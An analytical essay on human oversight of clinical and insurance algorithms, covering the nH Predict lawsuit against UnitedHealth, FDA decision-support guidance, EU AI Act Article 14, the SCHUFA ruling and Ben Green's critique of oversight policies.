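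In November 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in STAT, a health news outlet, that naviHealth had told clinical staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the software's prediction, and later within 1%. Former employees said that staff who missed the target risked losing their jobs. For a patient with a 20-day prediction, 1% is about five hours. Even if the target applied to an average over many patients, a case manager would have little room to disagree with the software, because she would have to offset any extra days by shortening someone else's stay.

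Patients' families sued UnitedHealth the same month, in a case named after Gene Lokken, whose plan had stopped paying for his care. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement and knew that it was wrong 90% of the time. The 90% is the share of appealed denials that were overturned. It doesn't show how often the software was wrong overall, because by the families' own estimate only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and those with strong cases are probably the most likely to do so. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions and is only a guide to the care a patient may need.

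In February 2025 John Tunheim, a federal judge in Minnesota, dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, partly because the plan had promised in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. A judge at this stage assumes the allegations are true, so he did not decide whether staff had to obey the software or whether it led to wrongful denials.

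A Senate subcommittee reported in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating more of its reviews during those years, but the timing doesn't establish that nH Predict caused the rise.

Some lawmakers have responded by requiring a human to make the decision. Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* describes a Texas law, SB 815, under which only a trained and qualified person may decide that care is not medically necessary. The law also lets the state's insurance department audit insurers' algorithms, which may prove more useful. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds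 on each. Cigna disputed the report, but if it is accurate, requiring a doctor to decide would have changed very little.

There is less evidence about hospitals, and most of it comes from individual staff. Lisa Bannon reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2023 that a sepsis alert went off for a leukaemia patient at UC Davis Medical Center. His nurse, Melissa Beebe, thought the alert was wrong but took his blood anyway. The hospital's rules required her to do so unless a doctor approved an override, and she said she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was mistaken.

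This is one nurse's account, and a strict rule might save lives if staff tend to ignore good alerts, as Copenhagen's emergency dispatchers seem to have done. But under a rule like this, nurses have to justify their decisions only when they disagree with the software. A hospital that wanted honest disagreement could ask for a short reason in a sample of both agreements and overrides. It could also promise not to discipline staff for overrides that were reasonable at the time but turned out to be wrong.

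### The American rule on independent review

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation helps determine whether the government regulates the software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software is not a medical device and so does not need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on which software the Act excludes. The FDA issued it on 6 January and replaced it with a new version on 29 January.

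To escape regulation as a device, software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals such as a heart trace, or patterns of repeated measurements.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- Its developer intends the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

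For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, the patients it is for and the data it needs. They should describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data they developed it on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show the doctor what is missing or unusual in the patient's record. The most important information should come first, to avoid overloading the doctor. These are recommendations, and developers may meet the legal condition in another way.

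A contextual explanation should include much of this, particularly the evidence and the gaps in the patient's data. But the FDA does not specifically ask developers to show the likely outcomes of the alternatives or the weights behind a ranking. The urologist could learn how the developers validated the software and still not know that it ignores erectile dysfunction.

The guidance is more permissive than the 2022 version about software that gives a single recommendation. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, an analysis by the law firm Cooley, calls this a significant departure and says that such software can now count as a non-device. The FDA's wording is narrower. Software that gives a specific treatment output or directive still fails the third condition, but the agency does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other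 conditions. The table gives some of the FDA's examples.

| Purpose of the software | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA continues to regulate |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting heart problems | Estimates future risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Estimates risk over the next 24 hours |
| Recommending an antibiotic | Uses symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
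| Choosing care for back pain | Recommends one course of care for chronic pain | Recommends care after an injury that may need immediate treatment |
| Predicting death around a lung transplant | Estimates risk at 90 days and one year, to help plan the transplant | Uses near real-time measurements to guide immediate care |

The right-hand column includes several urgent decisions because the FDA thinks a doctor with little time is unlikely to review the basis of a recommendation, and says that urgency increases automation bias. Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the agency cites only a 2004 aerospace article as evidence of automation bias. The criticism of the citation is fair, but clinical studies have since found that wrong advice can mislead doctors even without an emergency. A better objection is that the boundary is unclear. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways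 from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical". National Law Review adds that the agency moved most of its discussion of urgency from the third condition to the fourth, but seems to have left some of it in the third.

On paper, the rule works fairly well for the sepsis doctor, who has the least time to check the software's advice. Software that recommends doses for the next four hours would almost certainly count as time-critical, so the FDA would regulate it as a device and share the job of checking it.

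The man with prostate cancer gets less protection. His decision isn't urgent, and the software could work from a written scan report, a biopsy report and a PSA result without analysing any images. If it recommended only surgery, it should not qualify for the FDA's leniency, because he has three reasonable options. But if it ranked all three and put surgery first, it could meet the third condition, because the FDA accepts a prioritised list of treatments. Its exemption from regulation would then depend on whether the urologist could review the basis for the ranking. Even if she could, she might book the operation without doing so.

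If the man used the software himself at home, it would be a device, because the exemption covers only software for health professionals. The FDA says it will apply its existing policies to software for patients. Covington criticises the new guidance for covering such software only briefly.

The fourth condition concerns what developers intend, so a developer can meet it without showing that doctors review the recommendations. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can understand the information, but such a test could use a single case in a quiet room. A doctor who receives 30 recommendations in a shift and needs four minutes to review each one properly would need two hours, which few wards could spare. If her hospital gives her ten seconds for each instead, the software remains exempt, although the reason for exempting it no longer holds.

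Regulators could narrow this gap by checking how doctors use the software after hospitals install it. Bettelheim reports that the FDA is considering a new framework for AI-enabled devices, and that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes any monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. A new framework for devices might not help with the prostate software, because the FDA doesn't oversee software that falls outside the definition of a device.

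### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

In the EU, software that informs treatment decisions is usually a medical device that needs approval from an independent body, even if a doctor can review its advice. Needing that approval makes it "high-risk" under the AI Act, so its developer must meet requirements for data quality, accuracy and risk management as well as human oversight.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, decide not to use it, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act defines as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", particularly when the system provides recommendations. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system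 must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

This is much closer to what a doctor needs than a bare right to disagree. A hospital that disciplined her for departing from the model's advice would struggle to show that it had given her the authority to oversee the model. But making people aware of automation bias is a modest goal. In Qazi's trial, flawed suggestions lowered doctors' scores even though the doctors had been trained in AI. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or specify how much time they should have for each decision.

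Developers and hospitals also have more time to comply, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a package known as the Digital Omnibus. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its developer substantially modifies it later, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are not modified. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the obligations start on 2 August 2028. Both the sepsis and the prostate software would normally belong to this second group.

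The rules for medical devices could change again before then. The Omnibus moved machinery, but not medical devices, to a part of the Act with fewer obligations. It also lets the European Commission limit the Act's requirements where a sector's own law contains equivalent ones. In December 2025, the Commission had separately proposed moving medical devices too. If the EU adopts that change, Article 14 will no longer apply to them directly, and doctors will depend on medical-device law for any similar protection.

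Patients gain less from the Act than doctors do. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in some decisions that significantly affect them, but it covers only the stand-alone systems. A patient whom an AI puts at the back of an emergency queue may be entitled to an explanation, but the man with prostate cancer is not. He might have a better claim under data protection law.

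### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Organisations could long avoid the restriction simply by having an employee make the final decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

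A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score predicting how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA said the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise the law's protection would have a gap, because the bank could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which could, would not count as having made a decision.

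A urologist who relies on a ranking she can't explain is in much the same position as the bank. If the ruling applied to her software, the hospital would need a legal basis such as her patient's explicit consent, and health data rules would leave it few alternatives. He would also normally have the right to ask for human intervention, give his view and contest the decision.

It is far from certain that the ruling would apply. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. A urologist usually considers other evidence, and the man has to agree before anyone operates. A hospital would argue that his consent makes the decision his own, but that argument is much less convincing if nobody told him about radiotherapy.

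The court's test also measures how strongly people draw on a model, which is different from whether the model displaces informed choice. One doctor may draw strongly on a model because she has checked it against thousands of cases and found it reliable. Another may barely glance at it but let its ranking determine which treatments she mentions. The first doctor seems more likely to fall under the ruling, though the second threatens informed choice more. Still, the court looked at how people used the score in practice, which the FDA's fourth condition does not require anyone to do.

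### Do oversight rules make the problem worse?

Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to override the algorithm, and some require the oversight to be meaningful. In his view, people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies create a false sense of security. They make flawed tools look acceptable and let agencies and vendors blame the human overseer when something goes wrong.

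Green's argument applies to the American exemption. The FDA leaves some software unregulated because doctors can review its advice, but if they can't do that in practice, the advice may reach patients without any effective check. The argument also applies to the Alabama case, where the developer avoided liability by leaving the final decision to doctors. UnitedHealth's defence of nH Predict also relies on the claim that people make the decisions. If the families can prove that managers held staff to the software's predictions, that defence will look much like what Green describes.

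The argument is less effective against the AI Act because Article 14 is only one of several requirements. A developer cannot use a doctor's presence to excuse poor data or an inaccurate model. But companies and hospitals may treat oversight as a formality once they have completed the paperwork, and jurors may still blame the doctor.

Defenders of oversight can reply that Green is too pessimistic about medicine, because the intensive care doctors in Festor's simulation stopped most of the unsafe doses. But those errors were extreme, so the result supports relying on doctors as a last defence against obvious mistakes, not as a substitute for testing the model.

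Oversight also has purposes other than catching errors. The urologist can find out what the man cares about and answer for the advice she gives him, and both would still be necessary with a more accurate model. Green's evidence that people are poor at correcting algorithms is therefore less relevant to preference-sensitive decisions.

Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public should be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead. This would shift the burden of proof from the person who oversees the tool to the agency, but Green does not conclude that governments should simply remove that person.

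A hospital could apply the same idea before buying the sepsis software. It could plant a few subtle dosing errors in simulated cases, give its doctors the time they would have on a normal night, and count how many they catch. If the doctors miss most of the errors, the hospital should not list their review as a safeguard. For the prostate software, it could ask patients after their appointments which treatments they had considered and why they chose the one they did. Small hospitals may not be able to afford such tests, so a regulator could require developers to run them in several hospitals and publish the results. Each hospital would still need to repeat part of the test after installing the software, because doctors' habits and workloads change.
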